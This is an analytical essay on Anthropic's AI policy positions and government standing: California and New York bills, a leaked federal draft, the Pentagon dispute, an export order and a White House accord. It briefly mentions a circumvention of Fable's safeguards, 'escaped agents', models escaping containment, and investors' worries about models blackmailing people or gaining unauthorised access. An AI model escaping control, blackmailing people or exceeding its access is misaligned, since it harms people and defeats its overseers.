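### The ten-year ban, SB 53 and RAISE

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow fifty sets of rules. Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article, calling it too blunt when AI was changing so quickly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic's opposition can't have been decisive with a majority that large, but it was unusual for an AI company to oppose a measure that would have freed it from regulation.

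Amodei suggested replacing the ban with a federal transparency standard, which could then override state laws. At the time, he was willing to give up those laws in exchange for disclosure alone. This is hard to reconcile with a later statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that since 2024 the company had accepted overriding state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard.

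SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law in California. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on catastrophic risks before releasing powerful models, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Much of this resembles what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed the earlier bill, praised the new one for its restraint, according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*.

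Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It acknowledged that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so complying would cost it little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The law requires more change from companies that had disclosed less. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

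The endorsement partly supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53, because in it Anthropic asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. But legislators had just removed a requirement for outside audits, and Anthropic did not ask them to restore it. If Anthropic pressed for audits in private, letters to Wiener's office from that summer would show it.

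Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, the company's policy chief, complained that key definitions were unclear, that 72 hours was too little time to report incidents and that large fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The last complaint was weak. The Institute for Law & AI points out that RAISE applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training runs, and that such companies can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

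Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final version cut the fines and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic welcomed it, and Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws his company helped pass, which is a generous description of its part in the original bill. No public evidence shows that Anthropic asked Hochul to remove the ban.

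Anthropic's support for state laws has been clearer in 2026. Amodei says the company helped pass SB 315 in Illinois. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups backed the Massachusetts senate's frontier AI bill, while OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement closer to the one in Illinois.

### Chips and campaign money

Export controls limit which advanced AI chips companies may sell to China and some other countries. Anthropic has argued for stricter controls since at least early 2025, when it wanted the government to tighten a rule on global chip sales and spend more on catching smugglers. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling, and the Trump administration dropped the rule. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

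This position offends Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and owns some of its shares. But it also suits Anthropic's business, since the controls slow down Chinese developers who sell cheaper models and leave more chips for American buyers. The safety argument is serious, because a slower pace in democracies is harder to defend if China can catch up. Since both motives favor the controls, Anthropic's support for them is little evidence of which matters more to the company. OpenAI is a better comparison, because Mowshowitz notes that it has stopped supporting the controls, although it would benefit from them commercially in much the same way.

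In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's gift was large by campaign standards but less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company raised from investors that month.

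A committee linked to Public First supported Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, when he ran for Congress. Leading the Future had made him its first target. Anthropic's money thus helped the sponsor of a bill the company's policy chief had criticised eight months earlier. Bores later criticised Anthropic's own draft bill in October.

### From disclosure to the power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. Detailed laws could easily have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write better laws.

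By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly in Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks or have them withdrawn, with protections against political favouritism.

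Aircraft inspectors have decades of experience with what makes planes crash, whereas Anthropic had rewritten its own scaling policy only four months earlier, partly because it could not tell from its tests whether models were dangerous. An AI regulator would therefore often have to make decisions based on inconclusive results, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof.

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That would include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Covered developers would publish risk reports every six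 months and face fines that rise with their worldwide revenue.

The framework left open how the blocking power would work, including whether an agency could itself order a company to stop selling a model or would have to ask a court. Anthropic was firmer about state laws, saying that Congress should override them only narrowly, and only if it enacted a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. On the day of publication, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasted this position with President Trump's request for a law that would override the states' rules.

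Congress already had another proposal, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call described the draft in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which critics used as the standard for judging Anthropic's own bill.

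### The leaked federal draft

*Politico* published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. The 37-page text was unfinished: the findings section was empty and the penalties were left blank. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, pointed out that the text never mentions Anthropic. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the draft was the company's and said it represented the framework's proposals, "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

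The draft differs from the framework in several important ways.

| Issue | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, last edited 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Published standards, possible licences, ratings and random assignment | Register with the Commerce Department; no licences or standards |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
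| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, "without deference" to the department or evaluators |
| Updating the rules | The agency reviews who is covered every year and may issue guidance | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws | Congress overrides them narrowly, in return for a very strong federal law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation |

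The draft would have overridden the main parts of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which Anthropic says it helped to pass. It would have left in place state laws on children, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act treats state laws similarly, but Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Over the summer, the company had held that only the federal government should have this power.

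To see how high the bar was, suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help a novice release a deadly virus:

1. The evaluator, whom the developer may pay, reports the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The department makes its own case that the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and petitions a federal court in Washington.
3. The judge considers every question afresh and must weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
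4. If the judge agrees, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The word "imminent" makes the second step difficult. If experts think there is a 2% chance that someone will use the model to kill 10,000 people within a year, the expected toll is 200 deaths, but a judge could still reasonably find that no harm is imminent. Anthropic's framework had used a looser phrase, "foreseeable and material risk", in its definition of catastrophic risk.

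Weighing the harm to the developer also makes it harder to stop large companies. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion if a court suspended all its models for 45 days, eight times the draft's threshold for damage. A startup could not show a comparable loss. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law.

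Another critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned about this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping" and suggesting that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random. The draft included neither remedy. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, said that a law overriding so many state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic had asked for the same flexibility when it endorsed SB 53.

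The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim considered it the weaker bill overall, but credits it with good rules on companies' security and with provisions on models that escape containment and on automated research. The draft's computing threshold was a tenth of California's.

The most likely explanation for the high bar is the government's June order against Fable and Mythos. That hurried decision cut Anthropic off from its own products, which gave it reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz takes the risk of political abuse seriously but argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. A company can put a wrongly suspended model back on sale, but mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

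### What Anthropic said it would revise

The leak put Anthropic on the defensive, as Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed. Within days, Cimino offered some changes and defended the rest:

- **State laws.** He said the wording was "not precise enough". A new version would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.
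- **Blocking.** He defended a meaningful standard of proof but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised further discussion and no particular change.
- **Risk thresholds.** He said they came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

In defending the thresholds, he overlooks a difference between the two laws. California uses $1 billion and 50 people to define the risks that companies must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft used the same figures to limit when the government could stop a model. A company can report on a distant risk with little effort, so a threshold that works well for disclosure may be much too high for an emergency power.

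Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If both are right, the government could still have used export controls against Fable, and the draft would not have protected Anthropic from the order that probably inspired it.

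Cimino's best defence was that a bill without preemption may have no chance of passing, because some members of Congress will not vote for any AI law that leaves the states free to regulate. He added that the draft was not everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company's opening offer shapes the negotiations that follow, so opening with this draft suggested that Anthropic would accept an even weaker compromise.

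In early December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it. He said his staff had exceeded their task by turning concepts into a full document, and that the language on state laws was too broad (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). His account makes it less likely that he deliberately planned to weaken regulation. It also means that the head of a company that considers AI law vital did not check what the company was asking Congress to enact. He said he would join the lobbying personally from then on.

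### The November principles

Amodei's five principles of 30 November go well beyond the framework and the draft. The framework already included risk assessments and outside testing, but embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace for the whole frontier were new requests for legislation. Cimino had said in October that the ideas on pacing were so recent that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

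The proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A company that finished a frontier model every 180 days could then use its newest model for research only half to two-thirds of the time. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company further behind might lose less, so the law could shrink Anthropic's lead.

Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats would control both houses of Congress from January, though a bill could still meet resistance from the White House. Amodei was therefore asking for more regulation just as strict rules became easier to pass. An insincere company would have been safer making such requests when Congress was sure to ignore them.

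A dispute over another bill may better show what Anthropic will accept. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing it, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The dispute would support Anthropic's account of itself if the company was holding out for stricter rules, but it would look much like the dispute over Anthropic's own draft if the company objected to the government's powers.

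### Capture, or pressure for stronger laws

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because no company has published what these measures would cost it.

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to competitors | Anthropic's effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Moderate | Similar for large developers; most small ones exempt | Weakened it |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Defeat left it subject to state laws | The same | Opposed it |
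| SB 53 | Low | Higher for those that disclosed less | Backed it; says it sought more |
| RAISE | Low in its final form | Similar to SB 53 | Criticised the stronger version |
| Massachusetts bill | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI objected | Backed it |
| Chip export controls | Low, apart from friction with Nvidia | High for Chinese developers and chip sellers | Pressed for stricter rules |
| June framework | High if the government blocks a model | Similar for about four rivals | Went beyond existing US law |
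| Leaked draft | Lower than under the framework | Similar for large rivals | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act |
| November principles | High | High for frontier rivals, perhaps lower for followers | Went beyond the framework |

The charge of regulatory capture is weak if it means that the measures Anthropic supports would hurt startups. Apart from export controls, these measures fall mainly on a handful of very large developers, and Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that would have spared smaller ones. There is a stronger case that the measures would disadvantage developers who let anyone download their models. Anthropic can withdraw Claude if a court orders it to, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A power to stop models after release would therefore push those developers to prove safety beforehand, which could burden them more than Anthropic.

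Anthropic's claim to have pressed for stronger laws is about half right. It has supported laws that rivals resisted, and its general proposals have become much stricter. But it weakened SB 1047, criticised a stronger version of RAISE and offered Congress a bill that fell short of its published framework.

Most of the weakening concerned officials' power to act on their own judgement before any harm occurred. In 2024, Anthropic objected to a state office that would set standards and to lawsuits over poor precautions. Its 2026 draft denied the Commerce Department the power to set standards and gave a judge the final decision on blocking a product. A company can hold this view sincerely, especially after an abrupt government order. This approach also burdens Anthropic least, because the company already does much of what disclosure laws require, while an official with the power to block products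 could take its best one off the market.

The November principles would give the government more of that power, including over training. Amodei calls them an early outline, and the June framework's enforcement provisions became much weaker when his staff turned it into a bill.

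## Its standing with the US federal government

Members of Congress are more likely to act on a company's draft bill if they already trust the company. A company has standing with a government if officials treat it better than they treat comparable companies. Outsiders can check four signs of this:

- Officials meet its leaders more readily.
- They take its word where they would ask another company for proof.
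- They adopt its proposals.
- They are milder with it when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's safety-first identity could produce all four by giving the company moral authority, the influence that comes from being seen as principled. In *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010), the international relations scholars Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell distinguish moral authority from authority based on expertise or on a record of getting things done. The Red Cross can visit prisoners of war partly because both sides believe it is neutral. Moral authority depends on seeming disinterested, which is hard for a company worth about $1 trillion, and it has little effect on people who don't share the principles behind it.

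Officials also listen to companies that are rich, technically skilled or politically friendly. The government's treatment of Anthropic can be attributed to the company's safety-first identity only where these other causes don't explain it.

### From the White House in 2023 to the Pentagon in 2025

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House: Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had opened Claude to customers only seven weeks earlier and had very little revenue. Meta, which was much larger and had a well-known AI laboratory, was not invited. Size therefore can't explain Anthropic's invitation, but its technical skill or its reputation for safety could.

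Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee that July. He warned that AI might allow many more people to carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and he asked for a secure chip supply chain, a testing regime for powerful models, and money for the government's standards agency to develop the tests. The other witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics, so the senators may have wanted Amodei partly as an expert on the dangers. But Altman had appeared before the same subcommittee in May. Four days before Amodei testified, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies had also made the same voluntary promises to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights.

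President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Amodei had asked for similar measures, but so had other companies and many researchers. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that allowed it to test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

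Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to lead the institute's safety work, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. These moves suggest that the two organizations had confidence in each other, but few people have the skills for either job, so some movement was likely anyway.

Anthropic had good access and some influence in those years, but OpenAI had about as much of both. Anthropic was also about level with its rivals when the Pentagon began buying from AI companies on a large scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and around the same time it gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same maximum value.

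The Pentagon had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and apart from the later dispute over Anthropic's terms, the company had received only positive feedback on the model's performance.

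### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

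In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of a million phones. Its analysts have time to follow only a few hundred owners, but Claude could profile all of them. If no law forbids this profiling, the department's wording would allow it, while Anthropic's would not.

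The two limits rest on different kinds of authority. The limit on weapons rests mostly on expertise, because a developer knows more than its customers about how often its model fails, and a better model could remove the reason for the limit. The limit on surveillance is a moral judgement about what a government should do with a tool that works. The department's strongest reply is that elected officials, unlike a supplier, answer to voters for such choices, but this applies mainly to surveillance.

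Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the account the court treated as undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

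Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The agencies that cut off Claude or stopped work included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had earlier helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

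Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In a four-page justification, his department said that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who wrote the justification, emailed Amodei a revised contract and said they were "very close".

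### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A procurement law with origins in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | Any person who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
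| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Set aside that designation and the wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models" because of the company's statements to the press. Lin called the government's claim of a national security threat an "empty invocation".

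The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the law's definition depends on what a company does and not why. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behavior through training.

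Moral authority carries no weight in this reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic was principled, but the company still lost, because a customer that wants a tool without conditions finds a supplier that refuses on principle no more convenient than one that refuses for money. The argument could also apply to OpenAI and Google, since every AI developer shapes its models through training, but Anthropic differed in having openly said what it would refuse.

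Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as targeting deliberate subversion by deception, which does not describe a supplier that writes its limits into a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of the technology industry, but the association had supported Anthropic in the case.

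For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the order to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

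The courts disagree about whether the department acted because of what Anthropic said or what it refused to sign. The distinction matters less for Anthropic's standing with the government than it does in law, because both the statements and the refusal came from its safety-first identity. Anthropic told the department that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

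The case also brought Anthropic support that few companies could expect. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and ethicists, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Some of them may have cared more about free speech or limits on the executive than about Anthropic. But if the company has moral authority, these briefs are the best evidence of it, and they came mostly from people outside the government.

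### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. It had used such letters for Nvidia's chips but never for access to an AI model.

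Export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. The letter applied this rule to merely using a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as unprecedented and legally uncertain. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a French engineer in Boston ask Fable a question. Online services can usually tell which country users are in but not their nationality, which is probably why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

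The reasons for the order are only partly public. It came soon after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government did not publish the letter at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes Anthropic's description of the letter, which was that it cited only "national security authorities". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people the government did not want to have them.

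The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

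The government treated OpenAI more gently that summer. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported, whereas Anthropic received an order. A request gives a company time to negotiate and does not cut off existing customers. But the cases were not quite alike, because Fable was already on sale when its safeguards failed, while officials reached OpenAI before a general release. Google is not known to have received a similar order.

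Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed to the order. Its April statement that Mythos was too dangerous to release made it easier for officials to argue that a version with broken safeguards was a threat. Stan thought no other AI company's warnings had been turned against it so brutally. If officials took those warnings seriously, Anthropic had some influence on them, but that influence led to stricter treatment.

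### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei was at the White House. That day, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

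The accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and review by company boards, and says the White House was considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

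Anthropic's part in the pact looks much like that of the other companies. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei attended with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies accepted the same text. One of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips and has fought Anthropic over regulation, so signing was hardly a reward for a reputation for safety.

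Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace 17 days before the accord. The administration endorsed outside checks, which did not hold anyone back, but not a slower pace. His proposal may have had little influence even on the checks, since audits are a familiar idea and the other companies had their own reasons to accept them. Drafts of the accord, or an official's account of who suggested the audits, would show how much Anthropic contributed.

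### Identity, skill, size and party

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's positions on safety may bring disproportionate regulatory action against it. Companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't prove that officials have singled Anthropic out. But it fits poorly with the view that talking about safety wins Anthropic political favour. The Pentagon had already excluded Claude when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

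Anthropic's technical skill best explains why it kept its access in 2026. Amodei held talks with senior White House officials ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and only seven weeks after the president had ordered every agency to drop the company. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. Agencies badly wanted the model, even though the administration had not come to admire Anthropic's principles. Anthropic probably also helped its standing by briefing officials before letting outsiders use the model and by offering national security customers free help with securing critical software.

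Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about two days of its revenue in early 2026. The wider bans were a much greater threat. Anthropic told the court that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. The refusal was one of the more expensive stands Anthropic has taken, and it came after Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from the department's partners.

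Party politics is harder to separate from Anthropic's safety-first identity. Trump's attack was openly partisan. Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment on its failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two limits, in an internal memo from 27 February that *The Information* published. OpenAI had better connections, since Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump group. But Democrats have not been especially lenient with Anthropic either, as Casar's letters about its escaped agents show.

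In 2018, during Trump's first term, Google's employees protested against its Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Officials criticised the decision, but the Pentagon did not label Google a security risk. A company can therefore refuse the Pentagon on principle without being punished, even under the same president. However, Google gave up the work altogether, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon on its own terms, although it also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025 and now sells the Pentagon its Gemini models.

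OpenAI's contract could help settle how much the two limits mattered. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in his memo. If the full contract forbids mass surveillance and autonomous warfare as firmly as Anthropic's terms did, the limits can't explain why the department accepted one company and excluded the other, and politics or personal hostility is the more likely cause. If the contract allows every lawful use and the safety layer adds little, Anthropic lost its place mainly because it refused to give up the limits.

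## Its standing with US states, Britain and the European Union

The Trump administration opposes much of what Anthropic stands for, so its hostility is weak evidence of how the company fares with officials who want to regulate AI. California, Britain and the European Union have all asked AI developers for safety measures of the kind Anthropic favours. If Anthropic's safety-first identity wins it access, trust, influence on rules or milder treatment anywhere, it should do so there. But these governments routinely consult the companies they regulate, and officials may read Anthropic's comments on a draft without believing them.

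### California's laws

Senator Scott Wiener called Anthropic "a world leader on both innovation and safety" in a press release in August 2024, when he amended SB 1047, his first AI safety bill. He said he had accepted several "very reasonable" changes that the company wanted, though not all of them. He referred to other companies only as "many others in the industry".

This is the clearest case of a state legislator adopting Anthropic's proposals and mentioning its reputation. But Wiener also had a tactical reason to praise the company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed his bill, and accepting amendments from a developer known for safety looked less like a retreat than accepting theirs would have.

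Anthropic's lukewarm support did not persuade Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill 39 days after the company sent him its letter. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The veto does not show that he distrusted the company.

Newsom then asked the academics Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on frontier AI, which finished its report in June 2025. The group recommended more disclosure by developers, outside checks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his office credited the group's report. Anthropic had commented on a draft, which was open to comment from anyone. Anthropic's practices resembled the recommendations, but by then most of its main rivals had also promised to publish safety policies.

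Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust less than four months after Newsom signed the law. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), he said the company's leaders had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about their work's effects on society. By October 2026 he was no longer a trustee. His appointment suggests that someone who had helped shape California's policy thought well of Anthropic, but he was speaking for himself and had finished his work for the governor. It would be more troubling if he and Anthropic had discussed the trust before the working group published its report, which could be settled by the date of their first conversation about it.

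SB 53 follows Anthropic's practices in some places and goes further in others. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, which Anthropic already did. It also requires them to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic did not publish its first company-wide risk report until five months after Newsom signed the bill.

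OpenAI may have influenced the law too, and it got some of what it wanted. It had urged California to align its rules with federal ones, and SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of its own incident reporting requirements. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but it welcomed this provision.

The best documentary evidence of Anthropic's influence is the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which it requested in 2024 and which appears in SB 53. The deadline could also have come from the EU's AI Act, which already used 15 days for most serious incidents involving high-risk systems. California's lobbying disclosures show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what wording it proposed. Dated drafts from Wiener's office, with each company's comments attached, would show who suggested the deadline and whose suggestions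 he turned down.

### The officials who invest state pensions

Some state officials deal with Anthropic as investors. In November 2026, just before its shares began trading, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *Anthropic上市前遭质疑* (2026), reported three demands:

- Anthropic should explain how it would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of control over models, blackmail by models and unauthorised access to real systems.
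- It should give shareholders real power to hold its leaders to account, set an end date for the founders' special rights and disclose more about how the trust works.
- It should commit to public reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

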